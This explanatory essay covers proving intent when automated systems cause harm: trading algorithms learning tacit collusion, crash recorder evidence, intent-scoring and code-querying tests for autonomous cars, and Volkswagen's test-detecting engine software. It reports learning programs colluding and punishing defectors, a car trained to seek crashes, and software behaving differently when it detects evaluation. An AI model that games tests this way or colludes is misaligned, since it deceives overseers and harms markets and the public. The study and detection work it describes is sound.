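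Traders who know what an asset is really worth can earn more between them by trading less on that knowledge, much as sellers can earn more by keeping prices high. Heavy trading moves the price and reveals what they know. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated pairs of learning programs in this position. Each program was given the asset's current value, stored only the previous value and price, and chose among 15 order sizes. The two could not communicate. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and each session ran until both strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive rounds. Across a wide range of conditions, the programs earned more than they would have under ordinary competition.

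How the programs reached this outcome depended on how much random trading there was. When there was little, the last price was a fairly reliable sign of whether someone had traded aggressively. The programs learned to trade gently after a modest price movement and aggressively after a sharp one, which worked as a punishment for trading aggressively in the first place.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs avoided aggressive orders because of a learning error. An aggressive order sometimes lost heavily through bad luck. After such a loss, the program stopped placing that order, so it never learned that the order was usually profitable. A lucky gain didn't cause a lasting error, because the program kept repeating the order until its estimate of the profit came back down. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

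In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objected to calling any of this collusion. The Wharton paper describes the programs as acting without agreement, communication or intent, and Brown asked how there could be secret agreements without agreements.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, offer a way to test part of his objection. They copied a running simulated market, forced one program in the copy to stop cooperating with its rival for one round, and compared the rival's behaviour in the two versions. In a pricing game, the rival answered a price cut with one about 1.3 times as large, and the program that cut first lost money. In a trading game, learning programs of the same basic type had gone 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel, yet the rival never reacted, and the program that stopped cooperating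 profited.

Brown's objection seems right about the trading game, because two programs that both underrate aggressive orders haven't agreed to anything, even tacitly. It is less convincing for the pricing programs, which did punish cheating, though nobody had told them to. The difference matters for evidence because profits alone don't reveal it. Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices, some against a rival that copied their prices and others against one that undercut them. Both groups could earn the same cartel-level profits when later paired with their own copies. Only the models trained against the undercutting rival retaliated, and they enforced the high prices in just four of nine training runs.

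None of these experiments took place in a live market. Dou's programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, which would take between about eight months and 1,600 years at one round a second. A firm can run the rounds much faster in a simulation, and according to Dou and colleagues hedge funds often do train programs that way. But the program then learns from simulated rivals, and real ones may react differently. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues called the work qualitative and a proof of concept, and noted that all their programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier. Because of these studies, investigators have to take seriously the defence that a program learned to misbehave by itself, but the studies don't show how often that is true.

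### A ban on intent with nobody's intent to examine

If that defence is true, the law against spoofing is hard to apply, because the offence depends on intent. A learned program may have a functional intent to cancel its orders, but it has no state of mind for a jury to judge. Its operator may have wanted only profit, as nearly every trader does. Antitrust enforcers face a similar difficulty because, as Dou and colleagues explain, they look for communication between competitors or evidence of shared intent.

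One answer is to look at what the programmer knew, as the Singapore Court of Appeal did in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led to automated trades at highly abnormal rates, which gave the trader B2C2 a windfall. When Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can undo a contract when one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. Because programs had made the contracts, the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

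The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, they reasoned that an algorithm of this kind generally does only what its programmer has set it to do. The court asked whether B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he had set out to exploit that. It found no such knowledge and held Quoine liable.

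This approach suits deterministic programs, in which the same input always produces the same output. It is less helpful for a program that learned its own strategy after the programmer had finished. The programmer may know that cancelled orders don't affect the reward and that large orders move prices in the training market. Knowing of this risk could support a finding of recklessness, but it falls short of intending the program to cancel orders. *Quoine* was also a contract dispute, and a criminal court would be slower to rely on what the programmer should have known.

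The judges' view of timing may be more useful. The trial court had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that, on appeal, the relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was formed. What people learn while a program is running can therefore count against them.

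A second reply is to ask what the operator did once the pattern was visible. Suppose a compliance officer reports in March that a firm's program cancels 99% of its large orders and almost none of its small ones. The head of trading reads the report and leaves the program on until June. From March onwards he can hardly say that he expected the large orders to trade. His lawyer could still argue that he expected the cancellations without intending them, and that he kept the program for its lawful profits. A prosecutor would answer that the profits came from the cancelled orders. The order records could help settle that if they show how the program performed when it had no large orders in the market.

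But this reply rewards a firm for never commissioning the report. Duties to test and control trading programs deal with that by making it a violation not to check for misbehavior. The market access rule already requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to catch mistakes and ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements. A broker whose program had learned to spoof could violate that rule even if nobody there had noticed.

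Checks designed for accidents like Knight's might not catch such a program. Its orders could be normal in price and size, and look suspicious only when someone compares how often it cancels large and small ones. The penalty also matters more, because a firm whose program manipulates prices successfully makes money until somebody stops it. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times its $12 million fine, so it had a strong reason to improve its controls even without the fine.

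### Where regulators stand

Regulators have said more about the danger than about whom they would blame. According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler remarked as SEC chair that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that Michael Selig, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has talked about using AI for enforcement. Nikhil Rathi, who runs Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, warned in October 2026 that the pace of AI development had magnified the risk of market abuse, as Investment Week reported in *FCA chief* (2026).

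Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the possibility in a 2024 speech that trading programs could collude. He also warned that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Hall repeated the warning about collusion in November 2026, Jakubowski reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

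His colleague Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, seems less sure that the present rules are enough. She said in June 2026 that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that firms can't realistically have a person supervise everything an agent does. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* also quotes her as saying better accountability frameworks "may be needed". By July the Bank was exploring kill switches for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A kill switch could have helped Knight in 2012, when it had no procedure for halting its router and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect it.

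## What can crash records show about who or what caused a collision?

Road vehicles leave patchier records than trading programs do. Several devices may store data about a crash, each for its own purpose and for a different length of time, and an investigator has to combine the data.

### What each recorder keeps

The most common crash recorder is the event data recorder (EDR), usually part of the unit that controls the airbags. It keeps the last few seconds of readings in temporary memory, continually replacing the oldest. If an airbag fires, or the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 150 milliseconds, the EDR saves the readings it holds. The American rule, Part 563, requires EDRs to store the car's speed, whether the driver was braking, and how far down the accelerator pedal was. Steering data is optional. The European rules also require an EDR to record when a sensor has failed,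 so that nobody mistakes a missing reading for a zero.

Part 563 originally required only five seconds of readings before the crash, taken twice a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the American road safety regulator, required 20 seconds at ten readings a second by September 2027. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the change, so a quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from 1 September 2028, and all of them from 1 September 2031. Many cars will therefore have the shorter record for years.

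The longer record will contain about 200 readings instead of ten. At two readings a second, a driver could stamp on the wrong pedal and lift off again between readings, and the record would not show it. NHTSA also found that five seconds was often too short to capture what a driver did before a crash at a junction, such as rolling through a stop sign.

Part 563 does not require an EDR to store whether a person or the automation was driving. The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) records that information. UN Regulation 157, the international rule on automated lane keeping, requires a DSSAD to log when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a serious fault. If the driver overrides the system, the log also records how, such as by steering or braking. Each entry has a date and time, but the clock need only be accurate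 to within a second.

The UN working group on these recorders wanted enough data to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automation and the driver, according to Doherty (2021) in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*. Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs show that the group's parent body accepted that the data might help settle liability but did not consider this the main purpose. Later GlobalAutoRegs minutes show that by 2026 the group had moved its guidance into draft UN rules for automated driving in general. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, TRL expects such rules to cover how long the data lasts, who can retrieve it and how to prevent tampering.

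DSSADs are mainly for vehicles that can drive without constant supervision. A crash involving ordinary driver assistance may leave no DSSAD record, in which case investigators depend on telemetry, the data the manufacturer collects from its cars. Telemetry can cover a much longer period before a crash than an EDR does. But the manufacturer controls it, which has led to disputes over data that Cruise and Tesla withheld.

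Test vehicles and robotaxis often store much more, including what their sensors detected, how the software interpreted it, and video of anyone in the driver's seat. If remote staff help a robotaxi, the logs of that exchange should show what the car's software requested, what the employee could see, and what instruction the employee sent. Without them, investigators could attribute an employee's mistake to the software.

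### Ten seconds with three explanations

Suppose a car is driving itself along a shopping street when it hits a fruit stall and injures the stallholder. The driver says the car went out of control. Investigators combine entries from a DSSAD with readings from a 20-second EDR that stores steering data, and compare them with three explanations.

| Seconds before impact | Combined record | Software fault | Pedal error | Deliberate steering |
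|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 mph, automation on, pedals untouched | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 6 | Automation signals the driver to take over at roadworks | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 4 | Driver moves the wheel slightly and the automation switches off | Hard to fit | Fits | Fits |
| 3.5 | Accelerator pedal goes from 0% to 100% | Hard to fit | Fits | Fits |
| 1.5 | Wheel turns 20 degrees towards the stall and stays there | Hard to fit | Odd, but possible | Fits |
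| 0 | Impact at 55 mph, with no braking at any point | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The high speed and the lack of braking fit all three explanations, though they might make the strongest impression on a jury. The pedal reading is the best evidence against a software fault, because it should have stayed at zero if the software had been accelerating by itself. A broken pedal sensor could produce a false reading, so investigators would still need to examine the pedal. The software may also have contributed earlier by handing over control for no good reason and startling the driver.

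Distinguishing a pedal error from a deliberate act is harder. Someone who thinks his foot is on the brake may press harder as the car speeds up, so three and a half seconds of full acceleration don't rule out a mistake. The steering is more informative, because a driver who has confused the pedals can still see where he is going. But the driver might have turned towards the stall to avoid a child in the road, and only video would show that.

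Much of this would be missing from an older EDR. A five-second record would begin after the takeover signal, and if the manufacturer had left out steering data, nothing in the record would distinguish the pedal error from the deliberate act. The automation switched off half a second before the driver pressed the accelerator, but the DSSAD can't establish that order because its clock may be wrong by a second.

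### Tempe and software that worked as designed

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was supposed to supervise the car. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted the woman's movements.

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds it switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded its history of her movements, so it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

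The software recognised that she was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about the car braking hard at false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second pause before the system could respond to an emergency. It had also programmed the system not to brake hard if a collision was already unavoidable. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

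Connecticut Public (2018) reported the NTSB's early finding that the self-driving system had been operating normally, with no fault messages. The finding was accurate but could be misread as ruling out a problem with the system. The software had worked as designed, and the design contributed to the collision. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, its braking system avoided hitting her in 17.

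The records also contradicted the safety driver's account. She told investigators she had been monitoring the system's display and had not used either of her phones, but phone records showed she had been streaming a television show. In the cabin video, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

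The road video could have misled investigators on that point. The woman became visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but when investigators visited the street at the same time of night, they could see much farther than the video suggested. The cabin video showed where the driver was looking but not what she was looking at. Her lawyers later said the show had been playing on one phone while she read work messages on another. A driver could more plausibly think she was doing her job while reading messages from her employer than while watching television.

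Prosecutors charged the Uber safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Arizona's endangerment offence requires recklessness, a more culpable state of mind than negligence, but it does not require a death. Because she took a plea deal, no jury decided how aware she had been of the risk. Uber faced no criminal charges, although the NTSB found that it could have checked recordings of its safety drivers and rarely did.

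An ordinary EDR might have saved no data from this crash, because the car slowed only from 39 mph just before impact to 37 mph shortly after, too small a change to meet Part 563's threshold. But Volvo's factory-fitted modules saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data, which investigators used to check Uber's figures.

### A murder conviction supported by pedal data

Crash data can also support a finding of intent when a person is driving without automation. On 31 July 2022 Mackenzie Shirilla, a teenager, drove a Toyota into a brick wall in Strongsville, Ohio, killing her boyfriend, Dominic Russo, and their friend Davion Flanagan. She waived a jury trial, and a judge convicted her of murder. The appeal court upheld the convictions in *State v. Shirilla* (Gallagher, 2024). The only dispute about the murder charges was whether she had crashed on purpose.

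The EDR held less than five seconds of data from before the impact. It showed the accelerator fully down 4.6 seconds before the car hit the wall, and no braking. It also recorded a small turn to the right, a small turn to the left, and then a hard turn to the right 1.1 seconds before impact. Someone also moved the gearshift between drive, neutral and another setting.

A mechanical expert found no fault in the accelerator, brakes or steering. He also gave evidence against a pedal error, because he would have expected a driver who had made that mistake to lift off the accelerator at some point. He could not recall another crash in which the accelerator had stayed fully down with no braking. He estimated that the car needed about 17 seconds to go from 60 to 100 mph, so most of its acceleration happened before the short crash record began. A crash expert used surveillance video to calculate that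 the car had reached about 97 mph before leaving the road.

The experts conceded that some of the data was ambiguous. The hard right turn could have come from Shirilla trying to regain control, a passenger grabbing the wheel, or the car landing after it had left the ground. The EDR data could not show who moved the gearshift or whether a passenger tried to stop the car.

The defence also suggested that Shirilla had lost consciousness. She had a condition that could make her faint, and someone who fainted with a foot on the accelerator might not brake. A trauma surgeon agreed that she could have had a seizure and recovered before hospital staff examined her. The appeal court thought this unlikely, partly because she had twice stated on forms for the licensing authority that she had no such condition. Those statements are weak evidence of what happened in the car.

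The evidence that she meant to crash came largely from other sources. A witness had heard her threaten to wreck the car during an argument with Russo two weeks earlier. Videos recorded that month showed her threatening him, although other witnesses described them as a loving couple. The medical examiner first classified the deaths as accidents, then changed the classification to homicide after prosecutors sent him phone transcripts, videos and interviews.

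The trial judge said video of the crash "clearly shows the purpose and intent of the Defendant", which seems to claim too much for a video of a moving car. Gallagher gave a better reason for upholding the verdict, which was that the constant acceleration, together with the threats and other evidence, supported a finding of purpose. The trial judge also said one could only speculate about whether Shirilla had meant to die too.

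Her later appeals have not changed the outcome. Rumpf-Whitten (2026) reported in *Mackenzie Shirilla's appeal rejected by court* that the Ohio Supreme Court refused in June 2026 to review a ruling that she had filed a petition one day late. TMZ's *Mackenzie Shirilla Takes Fight for New Trial to Federal Court* (2026) reported a federal challenge in July. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Ohio Supreme Court denies Mackenzie Shirilla's latest appeal bid* that the Ohio court refused in September to reconsider.

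### When the automation might be to blame

In January 2023 a radiologist drove his Tesla off a cliff at Devil's Slide in California with his wife and two children inside. All four survived a fall of about 250 feet. The highway patrol soon concluded he had done it deliberately. Investigators did not yet know which driving mode the car had been in, but they did not think it had contributed, according to WOGX's *Tesla driver intentionally drove over cliff with family in car, investigators say*. Pasadena Now reported that investigators later ruled out the self-driving features as a factor.

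This check mattered because witnesses said that the car never appeared to brake, which would have revealed much less about the driver if software had been steering. He blamed his tyres at first, but his wife told investigators that he had threatened to drive off the cliff (Maxwell, 2026, *Attempted Murder Charges Dismissed Against Man*). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder before interviewing her (Los Angeles Times, 2023).

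No court decided what the driver intended. Defence doctors testified that he had been psychotic and feared that sex traffickers might take his children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man who drove Tesla off cliff with family in car was ‘psychotic’* (2024). A judge allowed him treatment instead of a trial and dismissed the charges in July 2026 after he completed it. The pedal and steering data would look the same whether he wanted to hurt his children or had a delusion that he was saving them.

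Proof that the automation was on does not necessarily clear the driver either. In an earlier California manslaughter case, a Tesla engineer testified that the driver, Kevin Riad, had switched on Autopilot about 20 minutes before the crash, Courthouse News reported. No EDR would have shown that. But Autopilot only assists drivers, and they still have to watch the road. Riad pleaded no contest and received probation.

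A record that driver assistance was engaged does not by itself show what caused a crash, as two Tesla crashes reported in 2026 illustrate. In Florida, a Tesla stopped in a motorway lane before a fatal crash, and police could not say why. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was engaged. The software, the driver or a fault could still have stopped the car. Another Tesla crossed a central reservation and killed a man. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that driver assistance was engaged in that crash too, but that the published data had redactions. Investigators would need to see whether the driver was also steering or pressing a pedal, and what the software was directing the car to do.

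In October 2026, a California driver told police that he had been asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving on when his car hit a patrol car and seriously injured two officers (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla driver says he was asleep on FSD*). If this is true, he was not thinking about the road when the cars collided, so a court assessing his state of mind would have to look at an earlier decision, such as whether he relied on the car despite knowing he was drowsy. He might have made that decision long before even a 20-second EDR record began. Telemetry could help if it showed that he had ignored warnings to pay attention.

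Cabin video could also help, because a driver who sees the automated car heading for someone and deliberately does nothing leaves the same pedal and steering data as one who is asleep.

### Germanwings and a rehearsed command

On 24 March 2015 an autopilot flew Germanwings Flight 9525 into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The autopilot was working properly. In its 2016 final report, the French air accident investigator, the BEA, used the flight recorders to show that the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend.

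About half a minute after the captain left the cockpit, the altitude selected on the autopilot changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet within a second. The aircraft began to descend, and the co-pilot later selected a higher speed. The voice recorder picked up the buzzer the crew used to request entry, then knocking and violent blows on the door. It also picked up breathing in the cockpit. The aircraft hit a mountain about ten minutes after the altitude selection changed.

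Someone who had entered one wrong setting by accident would have had ten minutes to correct it. The later speed selections make it unlikely that the co-pilot had collapsed as soon as the descent began. The strongest evidence came from the previous flight that morning, when the co-pilot was also alone in the cockpit and selected 100 feet several times before selecting a normal altitude again. Air traffic control had already told the crew to descend, so the aircraft's path did not reveal these selections. The BEA concluded that the crash was deliberate and planned.

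Investigators could see this apparent rehearsal because an airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least 25 hours of data. An EDR would have lost the evidence of it. The repeated settings show purpose about as clearly as a recorder can, because no ordinary flight requires an altitude of 100 feet over mountains. They don't show why he wanted to crash, so the BEA looked at his medical history and found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash.

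A good recorder can show which commands someone gave, when they gave them, and whether the automation was in control, but evidence of their reasons has to come from elsewhere. Even evidence that someone rehearsed a crash varies greatly in strength. Location data placed Shirilla's phone near the scene three days before her crash, and the trial judge treated this as a sign of planning. But a detective conceded that the location was only approximate, and drivers often used that road as a shortcut.

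## Can testing the system reveal what it was aiming at?

A crash recorder shows what happened in a single crash. If software was in control, investigators can often also put it back in the same situation, change one thing, and watch what it does. They can't do that with a human driver, who remembers the crash and knows why they're being questioned.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks a man over on an icy pavement, at a corner where a parked van hid him until the last moment. The robot could hardly have missed him, so the collision reveals almost nothing about what it was aiming at. Investigators can rerun its software in a simulation with a dry pavement and no van. If the collision was an accident, the robot should avoid the man in these easier conditions. If it has learned to make contact with people because they then jump aside, it should keep hitting them. But a robot that ignores people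 would also keep hitting some of them, so a good test has to distinguish aim from indifference as well as from accident.

### Scoring a system's choices

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a calculation. It uses a Markov decision process, a model that divides the world into possible situations, or states. For each action the system can take in a state, the model gives the probability of each possible next state. For a car, a state might consist of its position and speed, the pedestrian's position, and how slippery the road is. Investigators treat the car's software as a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every state. They also mark the states that count as the harm, such as a collision.

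A computer then works out how likely the harm is from a given state under different policies. Pmax is the probability under the policy most likely to cause the harm, Pmin is the probability under the policy least likely to cause it, and Pπ is the probability under the system's actual policy. Two measures follow:

- scope of agency: σ = Pmax − Pmin
- intention-quotient: ρ = (Pπ − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

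The scope of agency is how much difference the system's choices could make. The intention-quotient runs from 0, for a system that did everything possible to avoid the harm, to 1, for one that did everything possible to bring it about.

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian on a dry road. Depending on how it drives, the probability of a collision could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and its software makes it 0.75. The scope of agency is 0.8, so the car has a lot of control over the probability of a collision. The intention-quotient is (0.75 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 0.81, because the software raises that probability most of the way from its minimum to its maximum.

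On an icy road, the probability of hitting the pedestrian might lie between 0.85 and 0.95 however the car drives, and the software might make it 0.94. The intention-quotient is now 0.9, which looks worse, but the scope of agency is only 0.1. The most careful driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, so the software's high quotient is weak evidence that it intended harm.

A real collision passes through many states, so the method averages the scope of agency over all of them and weights each state's quotient by its scope of agency. If a collision consisted only of the dry and icy moments above, its quotient would be (0.8 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9, or 0.82, which is close to the dry moment's 0.81 because the icy moment has little weight.

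How culpable a car looks also depends on which policies it is compared with. A car that never moves hits nobody, so including that policy would lower Pmin and make almost every moving car look more culpable. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore left out policies that stop the car when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres.

### Three cars and a pedestrian

The researchers tried the method on a simulated collision at a pedestrian crossing, where a parked truck had blocked the car's view and cold weather had made the road slippery. The model had about 120,000 states, and the car could brake, accelerate or coast. If the scope of agency was at least 0.5, they counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. They treated any other result as inconclusive.

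The original collision was inconclusive, with a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of agency of only 0.18. The researchers then varied the scene, five versions at a time, changing how slippery the road was and where the slippery parts were, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. Across 21 versions, including the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency had risen to 0.50. Under the method, these values count as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian.

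The researchers also compared this car with two others in the same scene. Its figures differ slightly here because they drew the versions at random.

| Car | Versions of the scene | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Second | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intentional behaviour |

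The researchers could not confidently tell the three cars apart in the original scene. They could do so with a single version of the scene in which the car had more control, which is a good argument for changing the conditions.

The finding against the first car is less secure than it looks. The method keeps adding scenes until it reaches a conclusion or a limit, so a fluctuating average can cross a threshold by luck. That probably didn't happen to the quotient, which averaged more than 0.75 at every stage after the original scene. But the scope of agency only just reached 0.5, a threshold the researchers had chosen themselves. Their formula also counted as a collision any moment when the car and the pedestrian were within five metres of each other, along the road or across it, so a car that often passed close to people without touching them could score badly.

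A quotient of 0.86 means that the car's driving was much closer to the most dangerous policy available than to the safest one. A jury could also misread it as an 86% chance that the car was aiming at the pedestrian.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues list several limits of their method. Investigators need an accurate model of everything relevant to the event, and often no such model exists. They also need the software in the form of a policy, so they would first have to translate a neural network into one. Calculating exact probabilities takes a lot of computing. The model has only one decision-maker, and the researchers left the study of systems with several conflicting aims to future work.

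The most serious limit is that the measures do not account for what the system believed. A car whose camera mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may drive straight at her and score close to 1. Partly for this reason, the researchers claim only "incomplete evidence of intentional behavior". *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), recommends the same measures for determining responsibility after an autonomous system causes harm, but on the evidence so far they could only be part of the answer.

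Indifference is also hard to distinguish from intent to harm. A car that aims only for speed may endanger pedestrians almost as much as one that aims to hit them, and the quotient could be high for both. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs a situation in which the fastest action is not the most harmful one.

### Questioning the code

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) simulated a situation of that kind in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*. A self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way. The other car is signalling a right turn, so the self-driving car moves forward. The other car then goes straight on, and they collide.

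The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car by reinforcement learning. They rewarded a standard car for speed but penalised it heavily for crashing. They rewarded an impatient car only for speed, and a "pathological" car mainly for crashing. All three drove into the junction, so the crash alone could not show which was which. The researchers proposed two questions to tell them apart:

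- Could a different turn signal have led the car to stay where it was?
- If the car had arrived first, and the other car had not been signalling, would it have waited?

For the standard car, the expected answers are yes and no. It moved because it predicted that the other car was about to turn, and it would have no reason to wait if it had arrived first. For the impatient car, both answers are no, because it goes whatever the other car does. For the pathological car, the answers are no and yes. It ignores the signal, but it will give up a clear run through the junction to bait the other car into crossing in front of it, which a car aiming only for speed would never do.

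The experiment confirmed most of this pattern. The researchers broadened the question about waiting to let the other car be anywhere within a range of positions and show any signal. The impatient car always moved, but the standard and pathological cars both sometimes waited, so only the question about the turn signal separated those two.

To answer such questions, the researchers built a tool called soid, which translates the relevant part of the car's code into a logical formula. A solver then either proves that the answer holds for every situation in the chosen range or finds a specific exception, which ordinary testing could miss because it tries only a limited number of examples. Most answers took less than 20 seconds, but questions about a range of positions could take nearly five minutes.

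Unlike the intention-quotient, this method needs no model of how the world will respond, because it covers only what the car would decide to do. It can also examine the whole program, and so find errors that testing one part would miss. In another experiment, medical software wrongly classed a patient as low-risk. Its risk model was correct, but the program had given it a body mass index calculated from pounds and inches instead of kilograms and metres.

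The tool did not yet work on deep neural networks, which many modern systems use, or on programs whose behaviour is partly random. It also assumes the investigator has the real logs and the code that was actually running.

### What counts as aiming

These tests need a definition of intent, and Ashton takes one from criminal law. A system directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, could foresee by its own estimate that its action might cause the result, and aimed at the result. The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

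A system obliquely intends a side effect if it estimates that the side effect is almost certain to follow from its action or from the result it is aiming at. In an example that Ashton adapts from legal writing, a man puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to claim the insurance. If the bomb has a one in ten chance of exploding, the passengers' deaths are far from certain when he plants it, but they are almost certain if his plan succeeds, so he obliquely intends them. He directly intends the explosion because it is his means of getting the money.

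Ashton's definitions depend on the system's model of the world, whereas the intention-quotient depends on the investigators' model. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow could have a high quotient but wouldn't intend to hit her by Ashton's definition. That seems the better result, but intent in Ashton's sense is harder to prove because investigators have to discover what the system expected. Ashton points out that they can sometimes look inside an algorithm for its predictions, but some learning programs never explicitly predict what their actions will cause. Judson and colleagues trained their cars with such a method, so an investigator would find no forecast of a crash in them.

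Ashton also allows investigators to infer an aim if the system had an alternative that it predicted was less likely to cause the result. This test is too broad for most accidents, because a car on any journey could have reduced the risk by driving more slowly. Ashton concedes that a car designed to minimise bad outcomes might never leave the garage. It would help to compare the system's action only with reasonable alternatives, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues do.

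The Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026, measures something more general. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features: purpose, foresight, acting on its own initiative, persistence over time, and coherence. The average score places the system at one of five levels, numbered 0 to 4. In a hypothetical example, an AI system that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision averages about 3.0, which puts it at level 3.

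This could help a company decide how closely to supervise a system, but is much less useful after an accident. A high score shows that a system can pursue goals, not that a particular injury was one of them. The average can also hide a low score for foresight, which is what a court most needs to know about. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and still reach level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as a proposal that has yet to be validated, and warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

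### From the machine's aim to a person's

Even a perfect test would establish only the system's functional intent. The operator's intent may differ, as it did when the dispatcher used an ordinary delivery robot to injure an enemy. Proof that a robot steers into people on purpose would not show whether the operator wanted that, the developer chose the reward carelessly, or an outsider interfered with the training.

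Judson and colleagues accept that labelling a system "reckless" or "pathological" is only a start. They leave open how a court should treat an apparent aim caused by a software fault when documents show the people in charge wanted something else. Ashton argues that an accepted definition of algorithmic intent would make it harder for owners to claim they did not know what their system intended.

A test that investigators run after the harm shows what the owner could have discovered. If the owner had already run the same test before putting the system into use and received the same result, that earlier result shows what the owner knew. An owner who cancelled the test because of what it might reveal could be accused of wilful blindness.

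Investigators can also use test results to decide which documents to look for. Judson's pathological car sought out crashes because somebody had written a reward for crashing. An investigator who found that behaviour in a real car would want to know who wrote the reward and why. The impatient car's formula would include only speed. That fits a careless developer better than a malicious one, although a developer who foresaw the crashes and accepted them would have written the same formula.

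### An engine that recognised its test

Judson and colleagues write that "while the human can lie, the car cannot". This is a fair description of a method that analyses a program's actual code. It doesn't apply to tests that rely on watching the system's behaviour, because its builders may have made it behave differently under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device, which makes emissions controls less effective in normal driving. Regulators usually test a car on rollers while it follows a fixed pattern of speeds, which is public so that the test is fair. One American version lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that Volkswagen's engine software used measurements such as time and distance travelled to detect whether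 a test was under way. When it detected no test, it switched off some of the emissions controls, and in some cases the car then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

Small changes to the official test can expose this kind of software, which regulators could not have noticed however often they repeated the test unchanged. In an experiment from *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a car through the official European speed pattern and then through a slightly wavy version, in which its speed differed by less than 14 km/h. Nitrogen oxide emissions rose by 404 milligrams per kilometre, to about 3.24 times their original level. Another version differed by up to 15 km/h but changed emissions by only about 24 milligrams per kilometre, so not every departure from the official pattern had a large effect.

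A jump like that is suspicious, but it doesn't prove cheating, since there can be legitimate reasons for an engine to change how it runs. Further evidence has to come from the manufacturer or the code. In *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), Maximilian Köhl, a computer scientist at Saarland University, describes how he and his colleagues monitored an Audi's emissions and suspected a defeat device, which Audi later confirmed.

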